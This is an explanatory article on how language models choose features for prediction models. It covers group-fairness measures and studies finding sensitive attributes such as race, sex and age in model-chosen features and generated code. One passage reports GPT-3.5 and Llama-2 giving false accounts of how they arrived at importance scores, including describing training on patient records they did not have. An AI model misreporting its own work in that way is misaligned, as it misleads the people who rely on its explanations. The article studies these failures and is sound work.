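# Social bias in feature selection by language models, and why group fairness is hard to enforce on closed models

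## What feature selection and group fairness are

Feature selection is the step in building a prediction model where someone chooses which of the available facts the model may use. For example, a hospital that wants to predict heart failure may have hundreds of measurements for each patient but train its model on only twenty. Group fairness is a family of requirements that the finished model accept people, or make mistakes about them, at similar rates in different groups, such as men and women or young and old.

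Feature selection and group fairness are now linked because language models can select features from their names alone, without any patient records. These models are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Their associations with "blood pressure" or "postcode" come from text that contains its writers' prejudices. Those prejudices may affect which features a model chooses, and so how patients, borrowers and defendants are treated. They are hard to correct when the model is a commercial product whose internals nobody outside the company can access.

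### Choosing the columns

Suppose a bank keeps records of past borrowers. Five invented ones are enough to show the terms.

| Borrower | Income | Savings | Years in job | Postcode | Age | Repaid on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,000 | 14,000 | 11 | 4021 | 49 | yes |
| 2 | 52,000 | 3,000 | 2 | 4007 | 27 | yes |
| 3 | 29,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 4007 | 24 | no |
| 4 | 61,000 | 22,000 | 17 | 4021 | 55 | yes |
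| 5 | 45,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 4021 | 46 | no |

The columns from income to age are features. The last column is the outcome, which the bank wants to predict for new applicants. Feature selection means picking k of the d features and training a model on those columns only. That model is called the downstream model. The selector is whatever picks the features, such as a statistical method, a language model or a person.

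Using every column can make the model worse. Savings alone separates the three borrowers who repaid from the two who did not, but with only five rows, a column of random numbers would do the same one time in five. A model built on such coincidences overfits, meaning that it does well on the records it learned from and badly on new ones. The risk grows with the number of columns relative to the number of rows. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives the example of diagnosing cancer from gene activity, where researchers usually had fewer than 100 patients and between 6,000 and 60,000 variables on each. Columns also cost money, since each may require a blood test or a survey question. A short list is also easier to understand, so a loan officer can challenge the output of a model with four inputs far more easily than that of one with four hundred.

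Statisticians sort the classical methods into three families. A filter scores each feature against the outcome with a statistic such as correlation, and keeps the top scorers before any downstream model is trained. Filters are fast, but one that scores features individually can discard a feature that is useful only in combination with others. Guyon and Elisseeff construct a case in which two features are useless alone but together separate the classes easily. A wrapper trains the downstream model on different subsets of features and keeps the subset that predicts best. Thirty features have over a billion subsets, so wrappers usually search by adding or removing one feature at a time. An embedded method selects features while training the model.

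The LASSO is the usual example of an embedded method. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed it for linear models, which predict the outcome as a weighted sum of the features. Ordinary regression looks for the weights βⱼ that make the squared error as small as possible:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − α − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)²

Here yᵢ is the outcome for person i, xᵢⱼ is that person's value on feature j, and α is a constant. The LASSO minimises the same quantity under a budget on the total size of the weights:

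Σⱼ |βⱼ| ≤ t

As the analyst lowers the budget t, the weights shrink. The set of weights the budget allows has corners where one or more weights are exactly zero, and the best solution is often at a corner. A feature with zero weight drops out of the model. In Tibshirani's example, on men about to have prostate surgery, the LASSO kept three of eight clinical measures: cancer volume, prostate weight and invasion of the seminal vesicles.

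All three families of feature selection methods need data on past borrowers, including some record of their outcomes, to compute correlations, train models or apply penalties. In their basic form, these methods also don't account for which social groups the borrowers belong to.

### Sensitive attributes and proxies

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that is legally or morally suspect as a basis for unequal treatment. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, focuses on categories that have historically been used to mistreat people systematically and without justification. United States law protects characteristics including race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth. In the bank's table, the sensitive attribute is age.

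The simplest rule a bank could adopt is to strike out that column. This is fairness through unawareness. With X for all the features, A for the sensitive attribute and Ŷ for the prediction, the rule is

Ŷ = f(X∖A)

that is, the model f may use anything in X except A. It is a rule about feature selection, and anyone can check it by reading the list of features. In the words of a course text, Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, that check is also "the hardest to defend", because other columns can carry the same information.

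A proxy is a feature that is not itself a sensitive attribute but reveals one. In the table, both borrowers under thirty live in postcode 4007 and nobody else does. Years in the job reveals their age equally well. Several weak proxies can also be strong in combination. In the example from *Classification*, visiting Pinterest was only slightly more common among American women than men, but a whole browsing history of such slight differences predicts gender much more accurately. A proxy can also be useful for reasons unrelated to the sensitive attribute. Years in the job may help predict whether a person can repay, apart from what it reveals about age, so a bank that deletes it may lose useful information.

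### Computing the fairness statistics

Group fairness concerns a model's predictions, whereas unawareness concerns its inputs. Measuring group fairness requires a confusion table, which counts the right and wrong predictions of each kind for each group. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) uses the example of a hypothetical bank with 8,000 mortgage applications. A positive prediction means that the bank expects repayment and takes the application further. The paper calls older applicants the "experienced workforce" and younger ones the "young workforce". One of its scenarios follows.

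| | Experienced (6,000) | Young (2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, and predicted to repay (true positives, TP) | 1,400 | 140 |
| Repaid, but predicted not to (false negatives, FN) | 600 | 60 |
| Did not repay, but predicted to (false positives, FP) | 400 | 460 |
| Did not repay, and predicted not to (true negatives, TN) | 3,600 | 1,340 |

Write Y = 1 for a person who in fact repaid and Y = 0 for one who did not. Statistical parity requires equal rates of positive predictions, for any two groups a and b:

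P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalized odds requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1 the formula compares true positive rates, the share of good payers whom the model recognises. With y = 0 it compares false positive rates, the share of defaulters whom it lets through. The subgroup performance gap is looser, because it works with any measure of performance M:

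gap = M(best-served group) − M(worst-served group)

Exact equality almost never happens in real data, so researchers report how far a model falls short of it. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) uses the largest difference between any two groups, and the last column here reports the same measure.

| Statistic | Experienced | Young | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions, (TP + FP) / all | 30% | 30% | 0 |
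| True positive rate, TP / (TP + FN) | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| False positive rate, FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 25.6% | 15.6 points |
| Accuracy, (TP + TN) / all | 83.3% | 74% | 9.3 points |

The bank satisfies statistical parity exactly but fails equalized odds, because it accepts young defaulters at two and a half times the rate of older ones. Only 140 of the 600 young applicants it selects go on to repay, against 1,400 of the 1,800 older ones. *Classification* warns that when acceptance rates are equal but selection is careless in one group, that group gets a bad track record, which may count against it in later decisions. The model is right for 81% of all 8,000 applicants, but a bank that published only that figure would hide a nine-point gap in accuracy between the two age groups.

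Accuracy depends on the cutoff the bank chooses between yes and no. Many studies therefore report the AUROC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The subgroup performance gap is often the difference in AUROC between groups.

These criteria can conflict. In a second scenario from Bargh and colleagues, both groups have a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%, so equalized odds holds, but now the bank selects 43% of older applicants and 34% of younger ones. The cause is the base rate, the share of each group that repays: a third of the older applicants and a tenth of the younger. If p is a group's base rate, its rate of positive predictions is

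p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When two groups share the same TPR and FPR, their rates of positive predictions differ by (p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR). That product is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the model selects payers and defaulters at the same rate, in which case it is no better than a lottery. Someone has to choose, and the choice depends partly on what the bank knows. Statistical parity needs only predictions and group membership. Equalized odds also needs the true outcomes, which for many decisions nobody ever learns.

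### Closed and open models

Everything so far assumes that the analyst has data and can adjust the model, but an analyst who uses a language model as the selector may not be able to adjust it. A language model consists of its weights, the many numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, inspect its internal states while it processes a sentence, and compute gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the output. The developers of open-weight models, such as Llama and Gemma, publish the weights for anyone to download.

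Closed models, such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, run on the provider's computers, and customers reach them through an interface. According to Xian and colleagues, customers get the output tokens (words or pieces of words) and at best some log probabilities, which measure the model's confidence in each possible next token. In 2025, OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o gave log probabilities for only the twenty most likely tokens. With prompting-only access, users get no log probabilities and can only send text and read the reply. They can ask the model for a fairer list of features but cannot change how it produces the list.

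### Where the question comes from

The question of fairness in this setting began in a closing paragraph on limitations in *LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024; published in a journal in 2025). The paper showed that a large language model can choose features about as well as the LASSO from their names and a description of the task. Jeong and colleagues warned that language models may carry undesirable biases from their training text, which "can result in downstream performance disparities across data subpopulations". They noted that an analyst who selects features from data can select them separately for each subpopulation or change the training objective to account for group fairness. How to do anything similar with a language model was "not immediately obvious", especially with a closed one that users reach only through prompts. They suggested that it may be more reliable to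 combine the language model with data-driven methods or to put a human in the loop, especially where safety is at stake, and they left the investigation to future work.

The passage raises a concern that Jeong and colleagues did not test. They cited a survey for the claim that language models absorb bias, but nothing for the claim that a biased selector leads to a downstream model that serves some groups worse, and they hedged their suggested remedies with "may". One of their fourteen small datasets, COMPAS, would have suited such a test. It is named after a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, which had wrongly flagged African American defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. But the main results in *LLM-Select* are AUROC and average error over whole test sets, which would not show a gap like the bank's nine points.

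## How a language model chooses features

Jeong and colleagues tried three ways of getting a list of features from a language model. In all three, the prompt names the features and the outcome but contains no rows of data.

### Three procedures

LLM-Score asks about one feature at a time. In shortened form, with the bank's outcome in place of the ones in the study, the prompt is:

> Give a feature importance score between 0 and 1 for predicting whether a borrower will repay on time. Larger numbers mean greater importance. Explain how you arrived at the score. The feature is "savings".

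Write cⱼ for the name of feature j, c_y for the name of the outcome and M for the language model. The reply contains a score

sⱼ = M(prompt(cⱼ, c_y)), with 0 ≤ sⱼ ≤ 1

The analyst repeats the request for all d features and keeps the k with the highest scores. For example, if the language model gave income 0.8, savings 0.7, years in the job 0.6, age 0.3 and postcode 0.2, and k were 2, the analyst would train the downstream model on income and savings. Because each request contains only one feature name, two features that carry the same information may both score highly.

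The model writes the score without computing it from data. When Jeong and colleagues asked how much "number of times pregnant" matters for predicting diabetes, GPT-4 answered 0.7, GPT-3.5 answered 0.6, and three sizes of Llama-2 answered 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7. They then asked how the models had calculated these scores. GPT-3.5 wrote out a sum that came to 0.7, then a division that was supposed to turn it into 0.6 but did not. The middle-sized Llama-2 described training a logistic regression on patient records that it did not have. The GPT replies also give the score before the reasoning, and since these models write from left to right, the reasoning cannot have produced the score.

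LLM-Rank puts all the names into one prompt and asks for a numbered list, most important first:

r = M(prompt(c₁, …, c_d, c_y))

The analyst keeps the top k features. With this method, the model can compare features with each other, but a dataset with hundreds of columns may not fit into the prompt.

LLM-Seq builds the list one feature at a time, in a dialogue. If Sₜ₋₁ is the set of names chosen so far, the next name is

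c⁽ᵗ⁾ = M(prompt(Sₜ₋₁, c_y)), for t = 1, …, k

After each choice, the analyst trains a downstream model on the features chosen so far and measures its performance by cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the training data, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth has been used for testing. The analyst then gives the language model the result and asks which feature to add next. The search never removes a chosen feature, so it can miss the best combination. The result is a single figure for the whole dataset, such as an AUROC, so it doesn't show the language model how well the features work for any particular group.

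| | LLM-Score | LLM-Rank | LLM-Seq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One feature name and the outcome | All feature names and the outcome | Names chosen so far, remaining names, latest performance |
| Output | A number from 0 to 1 | An ordered list | One more name |
| Requests needed to choose k of d features | d | 1 | k |
| Needs data with known outcomes | No | No | Yes |

### An earlier method that needs probabilities

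All three procedures work with prompting-only access, because they use only the text of the reply. An earlier method does not. Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, gave GPT-3 a description of the task, a few worked examples and the name of a feature, and had it answer Y if the feature was important or N if it was not. They ignored the answer itself and read the probabilities behind it:

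score = log p(Y) − log p(N)

The method keeps a feature if its score, the log of the ratio of GPT-3's probability for Y to its probability for N, exceeds a threshold τ. For example, if GPT-3 gave Y a probability of 0.6 and N a probability of 0.3, the score would be log 2, or about 0.69. This produces a fine-grained score from a yes-or-no question, but it requires access to the model's log probabilities.

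That access helps little. OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-3 version that LMPriors used, so Jeong and colleagues rebuilt the method on the open-weight Llama-2 models and compared it with the average of their own three text-only procedures. Over fourteen datasets and three model sizes, the text-only average did better in 22 comparisons and LMPriors in 20.

An experiment by Choi and colleagues shows how much these methods depend on feature names. They added columns from a census income dataset, which describes different people, to a breast cancer dataset. The extra columns cut a classifier's accuracy from 89.4% to 85.1%, and selecting features with GPT-3 brought it back to 89.4%. But GPT-3 still marked age and gender from the census data as important. Age and gender do matter for breast cancer in general, but these columns contained no information about the patients.

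Choi and colleagues also warned that measuring success purely by prediction may hide poor performance for underrepresented subgroups. *LLM-Select* raised the same concern two years later, but neither paper measured the problem.

### GPT-4 against the LASSO

The experiments in *LLM-Select* are now history, since they used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, along with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. Jeong and colleagues began with fourteen small datasets of roughly 10 to 70 features, seven with a yes-or-no outcome and seven with a numerical one. For each selector they trained a simple downstream model on the top 10% of features, then the top 20%, and so on up to all of them. At 30% of features, GPT-4's average performance was competitive with the LASSO and nine other statistical methods. They show that comparison only as a chart, but they do give the area under the whole curve from 10% to 100%, which summarises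 how well a selector does at every length of list. For the seven yes-or-no outcomes, where higher is better, the areas are:

| Dataset and outcome | Random choice | LASSO | Best of ten statistical methods | GPT-4 with LLM-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit: high credit risk | 0.697 | 0.730 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| Bank marketing: client opens a term deposit | 0.741 | 0.882 | 0.885 | 0.869 |
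| Give Me Some Credit: financial distress | 0.704 | 0.778 | 0.789 | 0.750 |
| COMPAS: high risk of reoffending | 0.769 | 0.807 | 0.829 | 0.819 |
| Pima: diabetes | 0.727 | 0.783 | 0.786 | 0.781 |
| Australian cars: price above $30,000 | 0.786 | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.887 |
| YouTube: over 20 million subscribers | 0.695 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.847 |

GPT-4 beat random choice on all fourteen datasets, seven of which had numerical outcomes. It beat the LASSO on only three, German credit, COMPAS and YouTube, and the LASSO did better on every dataset with a numerical outcome. GPT-4 was therefore competitive with the LASSO but not equal to it. The setup may have slightly favoured GPT-4, which picked whole columns such as credit history. The LASSO picked among the separate yes-or-no inputs that the researchers had made from each column, so the same share of features could give GPT-4 more inputs. However,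 GPT-4 had only the feature names to work from, without the training data that the LASSO used.

LLM-Score, LLM-Rank and LLM-Seq gave similar results with GPT-4, so the feedback in LLM-Seq added little. Results with smaller models were erratic, and LLM-Score with the largest Llama-2 did worse than random feature selection on the diabetes data. Adding background on the dataset, worked examples or step-by-step reasoning to the prompt brought no consistent improvement. One of the optional examples, for COMPAS, included a judgement about fairness. It gave year of birth a score of 0.1, partly because the feature might introduce "unwanted biases". The results in the table come from prompts without such examples.

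Jeong and colleagues then tested only GPT-4 with LLM-Score on seven larger datasets, each with about 3,000 features. Four came from the 2018 American Community Survey for California and covered income, employment, public health insurance and moving house. Three came from the intensive-care records of a Boston hospital and covered chronic kidney disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and heart failure. The feature count is high partly because preprocessing splits each category and time period into its own input. GPT-4 scored only 238 names for the income data and 148 for the hospital data. When 30% of the features were kept, it was the best selector overall on the survey data. On the hospital data it did about as well as HSIC-Lasso, a relative of the LASSO that also finds curved relationships, and much better than random choice.

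The researchers also checked whether GPT-4's scores agreed with standard measures of importance, such as a feature's correlation with the outcome or the loss of accuracy from shuffling its values. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of features in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order. Agreement generally rose with model size, but the scores did not match any one measure in particular. A score of 0.7 therefore has no fixed meaning, and only the order of the features is useful.

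All these results are averages over whole test sets. The appendices of *LLM-Select* do not break them down by sex, race or age, although the researchers had the demographic data to do so for some datasets. For example, their summary of the hospital data groups the 38,976 patients into six age bands and shows that 42.9% were women, 10.7% were Black and 3.0% were Asian.

### Where things stand in 2026

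The most careful comparison so far is less favourable to language models. In *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) used eighteen datasets and reserved six for the final test. They tested two open-weight models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Unlike GPT-4 in the earlier study, these models also received summary statistics for each column, such as its mean and range, but nothing about how the column related to the outcome.

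They also retrained the small model for the task by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the more successful ones more likely. The reward for a set of features S was

R(S) = performance(S) − 0.01 × |S| / d

so that a shorter list earned slightly more than a longer one that predicted equally well. Only someone with the weights can do this.

The next table gives the average AUROC on three datasets with categorical outcomes and the average R² on three with numerical outcomes. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the downstream model explains. mRMR is a filter that looks for features related to the outcome but not to each other, and XGBoost importance ranks features by how useful they are to a model made of decision trees.

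| Selector | Features kept | AUROC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all features) | 100% | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| LASSO | 67% | 0.910 | 0.620 |
| mRMR | 49% | 0.889 | 0.692 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 0.878 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 0.819 | 0.571 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 33% | 0.799 | 0.596 |
| XGBoost importance, limited to a third | 33% | 0.890 | 0.646 |
| mRMR, limited to a third | 33% | 0.872 | 0.663 |

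The last two rows of the table are a control. The small language model kept far fewer features than the statistical methods, which could have explained its poor results, and the statistical methods had also seen the test data in the main comparison. Memar and colleagues therefore limited the statistical methods to a third of the features and to the training data, and they still performed clearly better. Reinforcement learning did not make the language model match them either, since it improved the R² but lowered the AUROC.

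Llama-3.3-70B came much closer, although it kept more features than mRMR and did slightly worse. The researchers did not test it with a limit of a third of the features, and they tested no closed models, so the study cannot show how the strongest models of 2026 would do. Using every feature worked about as well as any selection, so on these datasets selection gave a shorter list that took fewer resources to use, rather than better predictions.

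### What the names contribute

Memar and colleagues also measured how much Qwen2.5-7B relied on feature names. They ran it with the real names, with meaningless labels, and with the real names attached to the wrong columns. Each column kept its own summary statistics, and the model had to pick the same number of features each time.

Real feature names helped most with numerical outcomes, where they raised the average R² from 0.359 with meaningless labels to 0.556. Most of that gain came from one dataset, on Parkinson's disease progression, where R² rose from 0.296 to 0.712. For categorical outcomes, real names raised the average AUROC only from 0.759 to 0.775.

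Shuffling the column names hurt performance most on a dataset of house prices in Ames, Iowa. R² was 0.886 with the real names, about 0.854 with meaningless labels and 0.542 with the names shuffled. In the shuffled run, the model chose many of the same names as in the run with real names, but none of the same columns of data. It followed the names even though the statistics given with them described other columns.

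The feature names mattered more in *LLM-Select*, where GPT-4 was given no statistics. When Jeong and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "feature_1", the area under the curve on COMPAS fell from 0.831 to 0.622, below the 0.769 obtained by choosing features at random. With these labels, GPT-4 did worse than random choice on eleven of the fourteen datasets. Jeong and colleagues do not explain why it did worse than random choice rather than equally well.

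Giving the model data does not make up for poor feature names. *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection* (Li, Tan and Liu, 2024) compared prompts that described the features with prompts that listed sample values of each feature beside the outcome. On ten datasets, descriptions worked better for almost every model and task. With sample values, performance on yes-or-no outcomes even fell when the number of samples rose from 64 to 128, which the researchers attributed to language models' difficulty with long inputs.

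Li and colleagues also applied the method to predicting how long patients with lung cancer will survive. Such datasets can contain the activity of about 20,000 genes, and hospitals may be unwilling to share patient records with whoever selects the features. A language model needs only the column names, so the records can stay in the hospital. But the models could not make sense of gene identifiers, so the researchers looked up each gene in a public database and put its description into the prompt.

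They scored the result by concordance, roughly the chance that the downstream model correctly predicts which of two patients will live longer. Concordance was 0.631 with all the features, 0.652 with a random 30%, and 0.657 with the 30% that the language model chose. Most of the improvement therefore came from using fewer features, and the language model's choice added only 0.005 over a random one.

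Feature selection by a language model works well only if the feature names are informative and the data match the associations in the model's training text. No prompt can guarantee that match. Suppose the bank has always refused applicants with low savings. Everyone in its records has high savings, so the savings column may do little to predict who repays, but a language model would still score it highly because savings usually matter. An analyst who computed the correlation from the bank's own records would notice the problem. Jeong and colleagues name this kind of selection bias as a limitation of their method.

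How well names and data match varies from one dataset to the next. Lim and Yoon (2025), in *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering*, asked six models to rank the variables in eight datasets, and checked where they placed the ones most strongly related to the outcome. An important variable f earned

1 − (rank(f) − 1) / (number of variables)

so that third place out of eight scored 0.75. Together with two further tests, on the direction of each relationship and on cutoff values, this gave each model a reliability score for each dataset. The scores differed considerably between datasets, and longer descriptions did not necessarily improve them. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about the next.

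Familiar words also influence a language model when it builds new features out of old ones, for example by dividing debt by income. In *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024) gave four models a fixed list of operations to choose from on 27 datasets and compared their choices with those of OpenFE, a program that searches the data for useful combinations. OpenFE most often ranked each row within a group, for example by comparing a borrower's income with the incomes of others in the same postcode. GPT-4o-mini chose multiplication a third of the time, and five operations, four of them basic arithmetic, made up 94% of its choices.

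The new features from OpenFE improved predictions on 21 of the 27 datasets. Those from GPT-4o-mini improved predictions on 10 and made them slightly worse on average. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, used more complex operations, and their features improved predictions slightly. When Küken and colleagues replaced the names of the operations with numbers and asked the models to choose at random, the preference for simple operations disappeared, which suggests that the names had influenced the models' choices.

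### Memorised benchmarks

A language model may also do well on a public dataset because the dataset was in its training text. Küken and colleagues tested for this before their main experiment, for example by checking whether a model could complete rows of a dataset from memory. They left out 8 of 35 standard datasets because these failed the test with at least one of the four models.

COMPAS is a likely candidate for memorisation, because the news organisation ProPublica published its analysis of the data in 2016 and the dataset has been a standard example in writing about algorithmic fairness ever since. Jeong and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4 had memorised it. A test like the one above would settle only part of the question, because a model that chooses features by name can do so without having memorised the rows. It could draw on articles in its training text about which facts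 best predict reoffending in that dataset.

To guard against memorisation, Jeong and colleagues included four datasets from 2023, after the training cutoff of every model they used. Two were the Australian cars and YouTube channels in the table above, and the others covered basketball players' scoring and New York rideshare drivers' pay. GPT-4 clearly beat random choice on all four, but beat the LASSO only on YouTube. The intensive-care records are further evidence against memorisation, because access to them requires special credentials and the researchers built their own tables from them. GPT-4 can therefore select useful features from data it has never seen. But none of the four new datasets is about crime, credit or health, where prejudice in the training text would matter most, and GPT-4's good result on COMPAS may still partly reflect what others had already written about that dataset.

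## How social bias in training text reaches the choice of features

The training text that connects "savings" with "repay" also connects words with groups of people, and some of those connections are stereotypes. These stereotypes could affect a model's list of features in three ways.

| Route | Example at the bank | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inclusion: the model chooses a sensitive attribute | It puts age on the list | Measured, mostly in code that models write |
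| Overrating: the model scores a feature too highly because text ties it to a stereotyped group | It ranks postcode above savings because of what people write about one neighbourhood | Inferred from models' predictions and internal states |
| Underrating: the model gives a low score to a feature that matters for people about whom little is written | It ignores payments into an informal savings club, the best sign of reliability for applicants with no bank history | Inferred |

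An analyst can see direct inclusion by reading the list of chosen features, but detecting overrating or underrating takes data because the listed features look ordinary. To show overrating, the analyst would have to find that the language model ranks a feature higher than its measured usefulness warrants, and that the feature's association with a group explains the difference. To show underrating, the analyst would have to measure usefulness separately within the group concerned.

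### Sensitive attributes in generated code

Analysts often ask a language model to write the whole pipeline, the program that trains the downstream model, and the choice of columns is then one line of the code. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-5 Mini to write such pipelines.

Each pipeline predicted one of seven outcomes: violent crime rates, reoffending (with the COMPAS data), income, employee performance, insurance charges, creditworthiness, or success in the bar exam. Each dataset had two or three sensitive attributes, mostly race, sex and age, and up to eleven ordinary ones. The researchers also added three useless attributes to every dataset: an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number. They wrote 50 versions of the prompt for each dataset and shuffled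 the attributes. In the prompt, they told the model that it could use any attribute on the list but should use only useful ones.

The researchers had Gemma 3 27B read each program and list the inputs that influenced the prediction. Searching for the word "race" would not have been enough, because a program can load a column and drop it later. Gemma's answers were 98% accurate on 126 programs that one of the researchers had labelled by hand.

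On average, a given sensitive attribute appeared in 88.3% of the pipelines. The rate ranged from 71.2% for Gemma 3 27B to 98.6% for CodeGemma 7B. (These figures come from the paper's main text; the abstract gives an average of 87.7%.) The models did drop some columns. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, used 89.1% of the sensitive attributes but only 11.0% of the useless ones. In one of its programs for predicting crime rates, it left out favourite colour and kept race and the share of foreigners.

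Earlier studies of bias in generated code mostly asked for if-statements, hand-written rules such as "if income is above 40,000, approve". When Bui and colleagues asked the same ten models for if-statements, sensitive attributes appeared in only 58.7% of the programs (59.2% in the abstract). Tests with if-statements can therefore miss bias that appears in pipelines. For example, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B made no significant use of race when it wrote rules for predicting income, but included race in 94% of its pipelines for the same task.

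The number of available columns also mattered for if-statements but not for pipelines. With 5 ordinary attributes to choose from in the crime data, Llama 3.3 70B used sensitive attributes in 90% of its if-statements and 95% of its pipelines. With 90 ordinary attributes, the figures were 20% and 93%. This may be because each attribute in an if-statement needs its own rule, so a programmer picks a few, whereas adding a column to a pipeline takes one more word. If so, the 88% may overstate how often race or age would appear on a short list from LLM-Rank, where places are limited.

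The experiment also does not show why the models include these attributes. Bui and colleagues call the inclusion deliberate because the models dropped the useless columns. But useless columns such as favourite prime number are easy to reject. A model that kept every column with any plausible link to the outcome would produce the same result, whether the link came from prejudice or from accurate statistics about age and income.

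The study measures whether models include sensitive attributes, not the resulting harm, which depends on the data and the downstream model. Some fairness methods need these attributes during training, so the researchers read 180 pipelines by hand to check whether there was a good reason to include them. All 180 used the attributes as ordinary inputs, with no fairness method. The study did not test proxies, apart from city and region, which it counted as sensitive attributes in two of the datasets.

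### Instructions, size and recognition

Bui and colleagues then tested four instructions in the prompt. The general instruction was to avoid biased code, and the specific one was not to use sensitive attributes. The other two added a request to think step by step. In a further test on four models, they listed the forbidden attributes by name: race, sex, age, foreign, foreigners, city and region. The table shows how often sensitive attributes still appeared. The first row averages all ten models, and the other rows leave out GPT-5 Mini.

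| Instruction | If-statements, average | Pipelines, average | Pipelines, Llama 3.3 70B | Pipelines, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 71.2% |
| General | 57.7% | 90.3% | 85.7% | 82.9% |
| General, step by step | 48.1% | 81.6% | 67.4% | 70.4% |
| Specific | 47.3% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 58.6% |
| Specific, step by step | 41.5% | 58.1% | 45.6% | 41.3% |
| Attributes listed by name | not tested | not tested on all nine | 4.2% | 9.3% |

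On average, the general instruction did not reduce the use of sensitive attributes, and Gemma 3 27B used more of them with it than without it. Even the best of the four instructions left them in more than half of the pipelines. Listing the attributes worked far better. It cut Qwen2.5 72B's use of them from 78.7% to 2.9%, although the much smaller CodeGemma 7B still used the forbidden attributes 76.2% of the time. Listing them also requires the analyst to know in advance which columns are sensitive, and the model can still use proxies that are not on the list.

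Larger models did not consistently use sensitive attributes less often. Among versions of Qwen2.5 from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the smallest used them most often, but the 14-billion-parameter version used them least.

The models could also recognise the use of sensitive attributes when asked about it. Bui and colleagues showed nine of them 560 programs, half of which used sensitive attributes, and asked whether each program did so. The models' accuracy on pipelines and on if-statements differed by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. A failure to recognise sensitive attributes in pipelines therefore cannot explain why the models put more of them there. Asking a model to check its own list of features may catch some of the sensitive attributes it included.

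### How much the attributes influence the result

A program can include an attribute and give it almost no weight. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, measured influence instead of inclusion. They had GPT-4o and Gemini write decision functions, which take facts about a person and return yes or no without any training on data. They then changed one attribute of each person in a dataset and left the rest alone. If f is the function, u the person's other attributes, and a and a′ two values of the sensitive attribute, the function treats that person differently when

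f(u, a) ≠ f(u, a′)

The researchers counted a function as biased if this happened for more than 10% of the people in the dataset, a threshold they admit has no firm theoretical basis. They generated 100 functions for each dataset and prompt. The next table shows the share that were biased. In the first two columns of results, the prompt let the model choose which attributes were essential. In the third, GPT-4o had to list the facts it would use before it saw the dataset's attributes. In the last, the prompt named the protected attribute.

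| Task and attribute | GPT-4o | Gemini | GPT-4o, asked first what it would want | GPT-4o, told which attribute is protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk: sex | 21% | 32% | 1% | 0% |
| Income: age | 99% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| Income: sex | 78% | 84% | 36% | 0% |
| Income: marital status | 93% | 93% | 87% | 0% |
| Income: race | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Reoffending: age | 82% | 75% | 86% | 0% |
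| Reoffending: sex | 74% | 69% | 58% | 0% |
| Reoffending: race | 7% | 20% | 80% | 0% |

No data went into these functions, so the weight they give to sex or age comes from the language model itself. This makes them better evidence of what the model absorbed from text than pipelines are. They still do not separate stereotypes from accurate knowledge, since marital status may well predict income in census data. They also do not show which group benefits, because the test counts any change in the result, whichever group it favors.

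Race had little influence when the models chose attributes freely, perhaps because developers train models to be especially careful about it. But asking the questions in a different order raised the share of GPT-4o's functions for predicting reoffending that depended on race from 7% to 80%, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why. When they forced GPT-4o to use every attribute in the credit data, the share of functions that depended on sex rose from 21% to 62%. Finding no effect of race with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that race will have no effect with another.

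The most direct way to measure bias in feature selection would be to request LLM-Score's importance scores for race, sex and age and compare their ranks with the ranks in the data. Jeong and colleagues have published their evaluation code, and COMPAS, one of their datasets, contains all three attributes.

### Bias that remains when the attribute is gone

The closest evidence of overrating comes from an older experiment in which a language model made the predictions itself. Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, wrote out each person's record as text and asked GPT-3.5 questions such as whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, without giving it any examples. Among people who did earn that much, the model identified women less often than men, with a gap of 48 percentage points in the true positive rate. A small neural network trained on the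 same census data had a gap of 12 points.

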